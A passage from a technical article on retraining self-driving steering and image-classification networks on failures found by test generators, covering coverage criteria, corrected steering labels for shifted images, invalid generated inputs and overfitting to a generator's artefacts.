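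The severity of the failures did not have a consistent effect either. Pavlitskaya and colleagues suggest that including milder failures helps, but their results for the networks retrained on everyday changes are mixed. On average, keeping only severe failures did slightly better on adversarial images (61.9% against 59.9%) and slightly worse on corrupted ones (36.6% against 37.9%).

All the retrained detectors improved by about a quarter on clean photographs, far more than one would expect from learning to handle alterations. The original detector had trained on 10,000 photographs, and the failures came from another 5,000 it had never seen. Retraining therefore gave it new scenes as well as new alterations, as the rain and fog images in the DeepTest experiment probably did for Epoch. Every retrained version had this advantage, so it inflates the improvement but doesn't favour either side of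 the coverage comparison.

### Seven coverage criteria in 2026

Researchers have since invented many finer coverage criteria, and one of these might work as a guide even if neuron coverage fails. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, compared seven criteria, including neuron coverage and three forms of surprise, on classifiers of digits, house numbers, traffic signs and 100 kinds of everyday object.

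Vekariya and colleagues' generator takes an image that the network classifies correctly and applies changes such as fog, rain, blur or altered brightness. If the network gets the changed image wrong, the generator saves it as a failure. If the network is still right but the image raises coverage, the generator returns it to the queue for further changes. They retrained each network on the failures from one coverage criterion and tested it on failures from the others.

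| Images | Accuracy on failures before retraining | Accuracy on failures after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| House numbers | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| Traffic signs | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| 100 everyday objects | 0.4% | 85.4% |

Accuracy starts close to zero because the images are ones the network already fails on. Retraining raised it by an average of 77.5 percentage points, and the gains differed so little between criteria that Vekariya and colleagues reported them as a single average. The time needed to generate the images varied much more. It took about two hours on average with the fastest criterion, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the centre of its class. It took more than two days with the slowest, which divides each neuron's range of outputs into 1,500 sections and counts how many the images reach.

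Vekariya and colleagues did not test a generator that ignored coverage, so their results cannot show whether any of the seven criteria works better than altering images at random. Yang and Pavlitskaya did include such comparisons. Together, the results suggest that the choice of criterion is unimportant and that using one at all probably matters little.

How the generator picked its seed images seemed to matter much more. A strategy from an earlier tool, TensorFuzz, kept returning to recent images and found failures from only 7% of the available seeds on average. Vekariya and colleagues designed a strategy that limits how often the generator can alter any one seed, and it found failures from 78%. On the 100 everyday objects, retraining with TensorFuzz's strategy raised accuracy on failures by about 24 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 43. Retraining with the new strategy raised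 accuracy on failures by 84 points and on clean images by 3.

Vekariya and colleagues attribute this to variety, and a network plausibly learns less from many versions of a few pictures. But the seeds were the networks' own test images, so each network was retrained on altered copies of those images and then tested on the unaltered originals. For the everyday objects, the new strategy had used up to 99% of the available seeds and TensorFuzz's about 10%, so the networks had effectively seen very different numbers of the test images. Some of the benefit credited to variety could come from this familiarity, as with the neighbouring video frames in the DeepTest experiment. The comparison between coverage criteria is safer, because all seven drew on the same pool of seeds to a similar extent.

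For a steering network, the practical lesson would be to start with images from many different roads. In the Udacity recordings, 1,000 consecutive frames cover less than a minute of driving and vary far less than 1,000 frames spread over all the drives.

### When choosing images does pay

Coverage and surprise measure only indirectly how much training on an image would improve the network. *RobOT* proposes a testing framework that scores each image directly on this improvement and uses the score to guide the image generator. Even this score is worth computing only when something limits how many images a developer can use, usually the cost of labelling them.

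In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) studied a case where labelling is expensive. Hyundai was training a network to mark every pixel of a road image as lane, vehicle, road surface and so on, which meant that a person had to colour in each training image by hand. They estimated that labelling one second of video would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars at the public prices of a commercial labelling service.

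The Hyundai study used a faster version of surprise, which summarises all the training traces by their average and spread instead of comparing a new image with each one. The network was less accurate on images with higher surprise, with rank correlations between about −0.46 and −0.72 for lanes, road markings, road surface and vehicles. Hyundai's engineers could therefore leave the least surprising images unlabelled and assume the network had marked them correctly. When half the images were left unlabelled, fewer than 5% of that half had a serious error in marking vehicles, lanes or road markings.

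This saving applies to testing. The researchers also tested whether surprise could help pick better images for retraining, and the results were mixed. They trained a network on 16,750 images and then added more images containing vehicles, chosen for high surprise, for low surprise, or at random. The table shows how much each retrained network's marking of vehicle bodies overlapped with the human marking. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the network without extra images scored 0.383.

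| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Adding any images raised the score by at least 0.04. High-surprise images did best only in the smallest batch, where they beat random ones by 0.008. Low-surprise images did best in the middle batch, and random images did best in the largest. The same pattern appeared for vehicle wheels. The researchers cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when a developer can add only a few.

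Each network had only one training run, so it is hard to know whether a gap of 0.008 means anything. Doubling the number of high-surprise images lowered the score by about the same amount, from 0.433 to 0.425. More relevant data should not normally make a network worse, so differences of this size are probably noise.

The case for careful selection is even weaker for steering networks, because an altered image can usually reuse its seed's recorded angle and so needs no new label. DAVE-2 is also small enough that training on a few thousand more images takes little compute, so a developer could often use all the failures. Selecting images by surprise would be more useful if a person had to check or correct the steering angle for each altered image, as sideways shifts may require.

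## What steering angle is correct for an altered image?

Retraining usually labels an altered image with the steering angle recorded for its seed. That works for fog, blur and brightness changes, which leave the car and the road where they were. When the alteration changes where the car appears to be, the copied angle can be wrong, and retraining on it then teaches the network to steer incorrectly.

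The DeepTest retraining experiment escaped this problem because it added only fog and rain. But four of DeepTest's nine transformations move or reshape the whole picture, and Tian and colleagues assume that the steering angle should hardly change when these alterations are small. Two of the four resemble events that do call for steering. Sliding every pixel sideways by the same amount gives roughly the view from a car that has turned slightly away from the lane. Shearing the picture, so that the near road moves a long way and the distant road barely moves, gives roughly the view from a car that has drifted across the lane. (DeepTest's rotation matches neither event, because it tilts the picture by 3 to 30 degrees, as if the camera had tipped over.)

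### Steering back to the lane centre in two seconds

DAVE-2's training data contained shifted and turned views too, but its designers changed the labels. Bojarski and colleagues put three cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera's image shows what the centre camera would see if the car were further left. The team made other shifts, and all the rotations, by warping the image from the nearest camera. They replaced the driver's steering command with one that would return the car to the correct position and direction in two seconds. They drew the size of each alteration at random, with twice the standard deviation of human drivers' wandering.

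The practice is older than DAVE-2. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which describes DAVE-2's successors, reports that a 1989 network called ALVINN also learned from transformed images with corrective steering angles.

A worked example shows the size of the correction. Suppose the road is straight, the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the altered image puts it 0.5 m to the right of the lane centre. In two seconds the car covers 30 m. A car that holds a constant curvature $\kappa$ over a distance $d$ moves sideways by about $\kappa d^2/2$, so returning from an offset $y$ takes

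$$\kappa=\frac{2y}{d^2}=\frac{2\times 0.5}{30^2}\approx 0.0011\ \text{per metre}$$

This is a left turn with a radius of 900 m. The driver in the seed image was going straight, so the label copied from it would be zero. For a car with 2.85 m between its axles, the correct angle differs from that label by about 0.18 degrees at the front wheels, or 2.7 degrees at the steering wheel.

The single arc is a simplification, because the car reaches the lane centre still pointing 1.9 degrees to the left and would drive past it. To arrive pointing along the lane, the car has to turn left and then back to the right. If the two turns are equal 15 m arcs, the label at the start has to be twice as large, about 0.0022 per metre.

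The correct label also depends on speed, which a single image does not show. At 10 m/s the car covers only 20 m in the same two seconds, and the single arc needs a curvature of 0.0025, compared with 0.0003 at 30 m/s. DAVE-2 takes one image at a time and has no speed input, so it can at best learn a typical correction for each kind of road.

Designers also choose how quickly the car should return. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) uses side cameras 0.95 m from the centre and a recovery distance of 10 m. Its formula gives a correction of 5.4 degrees when the driver was steering straight. The single arc over 30 m would give about 0.3 degrees for the same offset. Either correction could be reasonable at some speed, but a label of zero would never return the car to the centre.

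### What happens without the correction

Suppose a developer trains on two images of the same straight road, one taken from the lane centre and one from half a metre to the right, and labels both with an angle of zero. The network minimizes its error by predicting zero for both, so it learns to ignore the car's position in the lane. Error on clean stored images may not reveal this problem, because human drivers seldom stray far from the centre. Error on shifted images with copied labels will fall.

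The damage appears when the network drives the car. A car that points half a degree away from the lane direction at 15 m/s moves 13 cm sideways every second and is a metre off centre in under eight seconds. A network whose output does not depend on lane position will not respond to the growing offset, though it might still detect that the car is angled away from the lane direction.

NVIDIA's engineers found a related fault when testing an early network on a small wheeled robot. They had trained the network on shifted views with corrected labels, but not on rotated views. The robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. After they added rotated views with matching corrections, it stayed on the path. This was a field observation without repeated runs, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which a car that corrects only its position reaches the centre pointing the wrong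 way.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) report better measurements in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, using the driving simulator CARLA. Their network uses a laser scanner as well as a camera, and plans a path instead of a single angle. They added a second simulated camera that changed position and direction at random, and transformed the labels to match. Collisions with static objects fell from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. CARLA places these objects only outside the lanes, so the drop means that the car left its lane less often.

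The overall driving score rose only from 43 to 49, with standard deviations of 6 and 8 across training runs, so the gain is uncertain. The augmentation also did little for a simpler version of the network that received turn instructions but no map points along the lane centre. Its score rose from 32 to 35, and it strayed from the route slightly more often. Corrected labels seem to help a network recover, but other parts of the design matter too. Jaeger and colleagues did not train a network on shifted views with copied labels, so the harm from copying is only predicted from the geometry.

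### DeepTest's tolerance and false alarms

DeepTest's failure rule is far too loose to detect a missing correction of this size. At λ = 5 the limit for Epoch is 17.7 degrees, or 5.6 degrees if the reported error is a root error. Even the smaller limit is about 30 times the 0.18-degree correction in the worked example, so a network that steers back to the centre and one that doesn't correct for its position would both pass.

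The limit is also loose for driving. If a car travelled in a straight line 5.6 degrees away from the lane direction at 30 km/h, it would be a metre off centre in 1.2 seconds. At 17.7 degrees, it would take 0.4 seconds.

Training, however, pulls the network's prediction towards the exact label at every step, with no tolerance for small differences. A copied angle can therefore teach the wrong response even when it is close enough to the correct angle to avoid a false alarm.

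Large shifts and tilts are a different matter, because there the copied angle can be wrong by more than the tolerance. Tian and colleagues therefore add a filter for the seven simple transformations:

$$|\mathrm{MSE}_{(trans,param)}-\mathrm{MSE}_{org}|\le\epsilon$$

For each transformation at each strength, they compare the network's average error on the altered images with its average error on the originals. They count failures only if the two errors differ by at most ε, which is 0.03 in their main results. If a 30-degree tilt raises the error by more than that, they assume the correct steering angle has changed and discard that tilt.

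The filter cannot distinguish a wrong label from a network that steers badly. If a transformation made the network steer wildly on nearly every image, the average error would rise and the filter would discard the transformation. Fog raised Epoch's reported error from 0.10 to 0.18, which would fail the test using the printed figures but pass using their squares. Tian and colleagues exempt fog and rain because neither should change the correct angle. They also exempt the coverage-guided search, because each of its images combines several transformations and the filter cannot isolate one. But the search uses shifts, shears and tilts, which can change the correct angle, so checking its images matters more than checking foggy ones.

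The team then looked through the 6,339 reported failures for cases where the network's steering was in fact safe, and found 130.

| Source of images | Reported failures | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple transformations | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Guided search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Total | 6,339 | 130 | 2.1% |

The overall false alarm rate is low mainly because 70% of the failures come from fog. False alarms are more common where the picture's geometry can change, and they made up 14 of Epoch's 129 failures on simple transformations, or 11%. All the authors reviewed the images and agreed on the count, but they call the check subjective and approximate.

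The count solves only part of the problem for retraining. A network may truly fail on a sheared image by swerving off the road, and the angle copied from the seed may also be wrong for that image. Tian and colleagues judged whether the network's answer was safe, but did not check whether the copied angle would make a good label.

### Searching for failures collects wrong labels

A generator that keeps only failures will collect a higher proportion of wrong labels. Suppose it alters 1,000 pictures of house numbers, each of which keeps its original label, and in 40 of them the digit turns into a different one. A network that reads 95% of digits correctly will misread 48 of the 960 unchanged digits. It will also disagree with the original label on nearly all of the 40 changed ones, mostly because it reads the new digit correctly. Nearly half of the roughly 88 "failures" will then have the wrong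 label, compared with 4% of all the images.

The same can happen in steering. If a network responds properly to a large apparent shift, its angle will differ from the copied one, and the generator may record a failure. Retraining on that image would train the proper response out of the network. Ordinary data augmentation with copied labels has the same fault, but it does not select the images where the fault is worst.

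*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examines how often labels change, though for image classifiers rather than steering networks. The researchers ran five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs, and asked 220 people what the resulting images showed. Two people judged each image. The researchers called an image valid if both people could assign it to one of the expected categories, and left out images on which the two disagreed. All the images came from seeds of one class, the digit 5 or a pizza.

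House numbers gave the worst results:

| Generator | How it alters the image | Valid images | Valid images that kept their digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting changes and blocked-out patches | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Faint noise | 96% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | Changes inside an image-generating network | 81% | 46% |
| Sinvad | Changes inside an image-generating network | 90% | 9% |
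| DeepJanus | Redraws the outline of the digit | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. Sinvad's house numbers were convincing but usually showed a different number. Depending on the generator, 54% to 99% of valid handwritten digits and 83% to 100% of valid photographs kept their original label. Riccio and Tonella also cite their earlier work, in which failures generated for a good network were more often invalid than those generated for a poor one, as one would expect from the house-number arithmetic.

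Newer generators can still change an input's correct label. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) alters the parts of an input that matter most to the network's decision. Human assessors judged about 90% of the resulting failures valid, but only about 70% kept their original label.

These percentages do not carry over to road images, because a steering label can be slightly wrong, while a digit label is either right or wrong. Fog and brightness changes probably make labels wrong much less often than the digit generators do, but large shifts may be worse.

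### Pictures without a drivable road

Some altered images have no correct steering angle because the road has vanished or turned upside down. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of alteration from earlier research and kept 32. They dropped rotation, shearing and reflection because these can distort a road so much that even a person could not choose a driving command. They also dropped two methods that redraw the image with a generative network, because the results often had unrealistic textures and colours, and one kind of blur that was too slow to compute during a simulated drive.

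For the lane-keeping task, they kept scaling and sideways shifts, although the correct steering angle for a shifted image is uncertain. For a separate task, in which a network labels every pixel, they removed scaling and shifts as well, because the correct labels would have had to move with the pixels.

They also limited the strength of each remaining alteration. They increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that level, and divided the range into five equal steps. For a later version of the tool, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026, *PerturbationDrive*) set the limit by having three people independently find the point at which they could no longer confidently choose a driving action from the image.

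This takes little work, since people judge each kind of alteration once instead of judging every image. But one judgment may not hold for every image, because fog that leaves a straight, sunny road readable may completely hide a bend at dusk. A readable image can also need a different steering angle from its seed.

### Better labels and what they cost

A developer can pay people to relabel the altered images. People struggle to judge a steering angle from a still photograph to within a fraction of a degree, so NVIDIA's labellers mark the edges of the lane instead, and software takes the line midway between them as the car's target path. Because the marks describe the road, software can use one set of them to work out the target path for any shifted or rotated view.

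The marking still takes a lot of work. Several labellers check each other's results, and a trained network flags places where its predicted path differs greatly from the label. The most experienced labellers then inspect those places. NVIDIA found that a few wrong labels in critical stretches could cause unexpected failures, and traced jitter in the predicted path to mislabelled data.

Human labels also solved a subtler problem. In 2019 the team's networks kept improving in simulation while their driving on real roads became less stable. The software shifted the view by warping each image as if the world were flat, which bends poles and other upright objects by an amount that depends on the size of the shift. When the label was the human driver's own path, a network could infer it from this distortion instead of from the road. The team tested for this with two recordings of the same motorway,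 one driven near the left edge of the lane and one near the right. Scores ran from 0%, where the driver's position had no influence on the network, to 100%, where the network copied it. Networks trained on drivers' paths often scored above 50%, while those trained on the marked lane centre scored below 5%. Drivers wander around the centre by about 20 cm, so the distortion is a weaker clue to where the centre is.

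An automatic filter takes less human effort, but it measures how closely an image resembles the training data, not whether the image is valid. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters, each built on a network that learns to compress and rebuild images like the training data. Each filter rejects images that its network rebuilds badly. The filters agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. They rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, most of which people could read, and accepted every altered photograph, including some that people found meaningless.

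Neither filter checks the steering angle. A road seen from half a metre to the right looks like any other road, so the image would pass with the wrong angle attached. A filter trained on sunny recordings might also reject the foggy images the developer wanted to add.

A simulator tracks the car's exact position, so a simple controller can supply the label. Lambertenghi and colleagues let DAVE-2 drive on altered images while such a controller ran in the background, recording what it would have done at each moment. The controller steers towards points marked along the road, using much the same arc calculation as the worked example. It uses the car's actual position and direction instead of the image, so fog can't make its labels wrong.

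Sideways shifts remain ambiguous even there. If the tool slides the image while the car is in the middle of the lane, the controller's label is to carry on. That would be correct if the camera had slipped on its mount, but if the car had turned, a nearly identical image would call for steering back, and the network cannot distinguish the two cases.

Simulated images also differ from real ones. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces this difference by rebuilding recorded real scenes in three dimensions, moving the car up to 2 m sideways, and rendering what its cameras would see. The team compared two sources of labels for the new positions. One was a recorded human manoeuvre that would bring the car back to its original path, and the other was a rule-based planner with complete information about the scene. The planner drives less like a person, but its labels made better training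 data. Neither source was reliable enough to use unchecked, so the team discarded paths that broke traffic rules or exceeded what the car could physically do. They were training large path-planning networks, and rebuilding whole scenes would be a lot of work for a network as small as DAVE-2.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) also builds its simulator from recorded human driving, which supplies both the images and the correct actions. Networks trained in this simulator have been used in a driver-assistance product that steers real cars.

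A controller with full knowledge can also produce steering angles that the network cannot infer from its images. In thick fog, for example, the controller steers smoothly into a bend that no camera could see. A network trained on these angles will probably learn to guess the average angle for foggy roads. *LEAD* (2025) addresses this mismatch by restricting the information the simulator's expert driver can use, so that its decisions depend less on what the network's sensors cannot detect.

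## Can the network overfit to the test generator?

A steering network trained on generated fog may learn to handle one program's way of drawing fog rather than real fog. If its error falls on the program's images but not in real fog, it has overfitted to the test generator. The usual check for overfitting, testing on images kept out of training, won't reveal this because the same program generated those images too.

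One way to measure the problem is to divide the improvement in the real condition by the improvement on generated images:

$$s=\frac{E_{real}^{before}-E_{real}^{after}}{E_{gen}^{before}-E_{gen}^{after}}$$

Here $E$ is the steering error. A value of $s$ near 1 means nearly all of the gain carries over to the real condition, and a value near 0 means the network has overfitted to the generator. In the DeepTest experiment, Epoch's error on generated fog fell by 0.08. If its error in real fog had fallen by only 0.01, $s$ would be one-eighth. We can't calculate the actual value from the Udacity recordings because they were made in sunny weather.

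### How a network can undo a fog filter

Suppose a generator makes fog by blending every pixel with light grey. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, it keeps 40% of the original value $x$ and adds 60% of a grey value of 200:

$$y=0.4x+120$$

The filter changes dark road from a pixel value of 80 to 152 and lane paint from 220 to 208. The contrast between them shrinks from 140 to 56, so a network trained on sunny images may fail to detect the paint. But the filter is easy to reverse, since $x=2.5y-300$. A convolutional layer can make this correction because it multiplies pixel values by weights and adds a constant. The network can also detect when to apply the correction, because no pixel in the filtered image is darker than 120.

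Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. By the standard formula, a share $t=e^{-\beta d}$ of the light from an object at distance $d$ gets through. With $\beta=0.03$ per metre, a driver can see about 100 m. The table shows the contrast between paint and road in such fog, before and after the correction that a network could learn from the flat filter. In clear air the contrast is 140.

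| Distance | Light that gets through | Contrast in real fog | Contrast after the learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 104 | 259 |
| 50 m | 22% | 31 | 78 |
| 100 m | 5% | 7 | 17 |

The correction nearly doubles the normal contrast close to the car and leaves the lane markings far ahead very faint. A network that relied on this correction would get a distorted view of the near road and little warning of a bend.

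Filtered fog also keeps traces of the sunny day in the seed image, such as tree shadows on the road, which real fog mostly removes by scattering sunlight. Tian and colleagues did not examine how the retrained Epoch handled fog, so this example only shows what could happen.

### From the retraining images to real weather

A low error is stronger evidence of improvement when the test images differ more from the retraining images. Testing on the retraining images themselves shows only that training had some effect. New frames with the same transformation are a better test, and changing the severity, such as by thickening the fog, is better still. A developer can also test on a transformation absent from retraining, such as blur, to see how broadly the network has improved, or on fog from a different program, to check whether it has learned about fog itself. The strongest test uses real weather.

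Networks have also been retrained on generated images that simulate problems other than weather. *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Aarya, 2023) addresses the camera tilt that occurs when one wheel drops into a pothole. Aarya built three-dimensional models of 600 potholes, estimated how far each would tilt a Toyota Corolla, and rotated recorded road images by angles from the resulting distribution. Aarya did not search for failures, so this was ordinary data augmentation.

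The network was trained for 50 epochs on about 500,000 images from Audi and Honda recordings. It was trained to give the same steering angle on a tilted image as a pre-trained NVIDIA network gave on the original. The error on tilted validation images settled at about 2.3%, which Aarya does not convert into degrees.

The validation tilts came from the same doubtful calculation as the training tilts. The average pothole was 62 mm deep. A rigid car 1,780 mm wide that drops 62 mm on one side tilts by about 2 degrees, but Aarya's formula doubles the depth and gives 4. The formula gives about 3 degrees for the shallowest pothole and 7 for the deepest. Aarya also ignored the suspension, and acknowledges that this probably made the angles harsher than in a real car. A test at 2 degrees would have shown whether the network could handle tilts smaller than those it trained on.

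The table places this experiment and the two earlier ones on the scale of tests.

| Test images | What a low error rules out | Steering experiments that tested this |
|---|---|---|
| The retraining images themselves | Training that had no effect | Kim and colleagues, for 100 of their test images |
| New frames, same transformation | Memory of particular pictures | Tian and colleagues; Aarya; Kim and colleagues, for their other test images |
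| Same transformation, new severity | A correction that works at only one strength | None of the three |
| A new transformation | Learning limited to one kind of alteration | None of the three |
| A different generator for the same condition | Reliance on one program's artefacts | None of the three |
| Real weather or a real pothole | Reliance on anything artificial | None of the three |

Tian and colleagues' test on new frames was itself weak, because many of those frames were nearly identical to retraining frames.

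Two of the teams could have run a stronger test with images they already had. Kim and colleagues altered images in three ways, but they tested each retrained network only on the kind of alteration it had trained on. They could have taken the network retrained on images with black rectangles and tested it on the images with altered lighting. Tian and colleagues retrained the Epoch network on rain and fog, and they could have tested it on their seven other transformations, including blur and contrast.

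Some researchers have tested steering networks on perturbations absent from training, mainly to compare retraining with ordinary data augmentation. Others have tested driving in simulated weather. The more detailed evidence on transfer between generators comes from image classifiers.

### Training on one kind of altered image and testing on another

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained eight classifiers on one or the other of two kinds of altered image, then tested them on both. DeepHunter produced one kind by rotating images, blurring them and changing their brightness, with coverage guiding the changes in this study. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an adversarial attack, produced the other. PGD uses the network's own weights to calculate pixel changes, which it applies in small steps while keeping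 every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

On handwritten digits, PGD changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas in DeepHunter's images the most heavily altered pixel changed by 0.96 or more on average.

The table shows how retraining changed accuracy, in percentage points. The figures for digits and house numbers are averages over three networks each.

| Classifier | Retrained on | Clean images | DeepHunter images | PGD images |
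|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepHunter | 0.0 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| Handwritten digits | PGD | −1.6 | +1.6 | +19.7 |
| House numbers | DeepHunter | +3.3 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| House numbers | PGD | −5.0 | −4.9 | +47.3 |
| Everyday photographs (ResNet-20) | DeepHunter | −16.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Everyday photographs (ResNet-20) | PGD | −5.0 | −1.7 | +36.6 |

The pattern is clearest on house numbers. Retraining on PGD images raised accuracy on those images by 47 points and lowered it on DeepHunter images by 5. Retraining on DeepHunter images raised accuracy on those images and on clean ones, but accuracy on PGD images was only between 0% and 1.1%.

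Yan and colleagues conclude that each kind of retraining protects only against the kind of image it used. The digit networks are a partial exception, because PGD retraining improved their accuracy on DeepHunter images almost as much as DeepHunter retraining did. But they already classified 88% to 90% of those images correctly, so they had little room to improve.

One more network, VGG-16, is missing from the table because retraining on DeepHunter images ruined it. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell from about 93% to 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. The researchers blame DeepHunter's large alterations, which made it hard for training to settle. (Their description of the design names DeepXplore and surprise adequacy as the sources of the coverage-guided images, but their results describe DeepHunter's.)

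Yang and colleagues repeated the study and confirmed that retraining on gradient-based attacks does not protect a classifier against coverage-driven test images, but they again report p-values without effect sizes.

These experiments probably overstate the problem for weather, because a rotated picture has little in common with one that has imperceptible pixel changes, whereas two fog programs are both meant to imitate fog. Training on one everyday distortion and testing on another is a closer comparison for fog and rain.

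### Networks trained on a single distortion

The best-known experiment of that kind is in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), which compared classifiers with people on distorted photographs. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did very poorly on most others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

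Other researchers still use the images and networks from that experiment. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares human and machine errors on the same benchmark, which has 16 object categories, 12 distortion families and about 83,000 human judgments. Some of the networks it compares were trained on a single distortion and others on a mixture.

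Some more recent retraining studies appear to test transfer but do not. Vekariya and colleagues tested retrained classifiers across coverage criteria in 2026, but the same fog, rain, blur and brightness changes had produced all of the failures, so we can infer little from the gains about performance on an unfamiliar transformation.

Classifiers and steering networks can also benefit by different amounts from ignoring distortion. Recognising a cat in heavy noise takes fine detail, but a steering network may need only two faint lines to follow a straight road. The failure to transfer in classifiers is a reason to expect trouble in steering, but it does not show how much.

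### Gains that reached real photographs

The strongest evidence against the overfitting worry comes from *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), which used generated images to retrain a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph, then tested the network on real images. The generator, DESIGNATE, moves a virtual car around a simulated city and searches for scenes that the network labels badly and that differ from those it has already found. A second network turns the simulator's map of each scene into a realistic street picture.

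The network originally trained on 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities. For each method, the team added as many as 900 generated images, and they repeated the retraining ten times. As a control, they also trained for 100 extra epochs on the original photographs alone. The table shows how well each network marked the cars in 500 real photographs. A score of 1 means perfect overlap with the human marking.

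| Images added to the training data | Median overlap for cars |
|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 0.82 |
| None, but 100 extra epochs | 0.84 |
| Photographs with altered weather | 0.84 |
| Random simulated scenes, made realistic | 0.85 |
| Simulated scenes from the search, not made realistic | 0.86 |
| Simulated scenes from the search, made realistic | 0.90 |

Training on generated images can therefore improve results on real ones. The choice of failures also mattered, since realistic scenes from the search did better than random ones. But the network that made the scenes realistic was trained on Cityscapes, so its images resembled the test photographs. The gain is evidence of transfer to more photographs from the same collection, but not to other cities or bad weather.

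The result for altered weather is closer to the steering experiments. These images came from TACTIC, a generator that uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a night, rain, snow or sunshine version. Retraining on them did no better than the extra epochs, even though it had the advantage of using images made from 220 of the 500 test photographs. The cars had vanished from the rain and daytime snow pictures, but the labels still marked them. Cityscapes shows mostly good weather, so we can't tell from this test whether the other pictures would have helped in real snow or at night.

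The same team's second experiment, on photographs of the surface of Mars, used a much cruder simulator and came closer to showing overfitting. Without the step that made the simulator's scenes realistic, the search found the images that the network labelled worst, with a median overlap of 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the realistic version. Retraining on these images gave a median overlap of 0.46 on real Mars photographs, slightly below the 0.47 from extra epochs alone. Retraining on the realistic images gave 0.53.

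The generator that was best at making the network fail produced the least useful training data. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that many of these failures came from the simulator's lack of realism and would not occur on Mars. They did not test the retrained network on crude simulator images, so it is unclear whether it learned to handle the simulator or learned little.

Results on unseen distortions and clean images are also mixed. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' person detectors improved on noise, blur and weather after retraining, but the retraining data also included thousands of new scenes, which may explain the improvement. In the study by Yan and colleagues, retraining on DeepHunter images raised clean accuracy for all three networks that classify house numbers and sharply lowered it for both networks that classify photographs. A gain on clean images is good evidence that retraining did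 no harm, but not that the network would cope with a different kind of fog.

### Why varied transformations should transfer better

The fog example suggests why a mixture of transformations should help. The single correction $x=2.5y-300$ works because every filtered image keeps the same 40% of the original brightness. If the generator varies that share at random between 20% and 90%, no fixed correction works for every image, and the network has to learn one that adapts to the strength of the fog.

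One such method is to compare each pixel with its neighbours. In a small patch of road, a fog filter multiplies all pixel values by nearly the same factor and adds nearly the same constant. Subtracting the average of the patch removes the constant, and dividing by the spread of its values removes the factor. This leaves the pattern of paint and road, whatever the strength of the fog. The method also works in real fog, where the factor changes with distance but hardly changes within one patch. It fails only when the contrast is so low that camera noise hides the pattern, as might happen at 100 m in the earlier table.

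Adding blur, rain and lighting changes should have a similar effect. A network could still learn a separate correction for each, but as their number grows, relying on features that remain under all of them, such as the rough direction of the lane edges, becomes easier. This argument is plausible, but the three steering experiments do not test it. Variety within one family also has limits, because a network that has learned to handle every strength of fog has had no practice with a tilted camera.

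### Testing, retraining and testing again with the same generator

A developer who treats failures as bugs will naturally rerun the same generator after retraining and expect fewer failures. The count will almost certainly fall, whether the network has learned to steer better in fog or only to handle the generator's fog filter.

DeepTest's failure rule allows larger errors as the network's own error grows, so the failure count can fall because the network has become worse. Suppose retraining raises the MSE on clean images from 0.010 to 0.014. With λ = 5, the permitted error rises from 5.6 to 6.6 degrees, and some images that used to fail now pass. Keeping the original network's limit in every round avoids this.

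Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru built the whole loop of testing and retraining for image classifiers in a student project report, *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (2024). Their program tests a classifier with a pool of metamorphic relations, uses the transformations it fails on to make new training images, and repeats this for 30 cycles. They measure robustness as the share of metamorphic tests passed, and the tests come from the same pool as the training transformations.

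On CIFAR-10, average robustness was 76% with standard training and 85% with the loop, a gain of 9 points, although the report's abstract gives the gain as 17. Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.25%. This accuracy measure counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's top five guesses, so random guessing among the ten classes would score 50%.

On a harder set with 100 classes, one network trained in the standard way passed 100% of the metamorphic tests with an accuracy of 6%, when guessing would score 5%. As Mostafa and colleagues point out, a network that gives the same answer to every picture passes every test that checks whether its answer changes. With plentiful labelled data, every network they trained on this set had an accuracy between 22% and 28% and scored 100% for robustness, so the robustness score could not distinguish between them.

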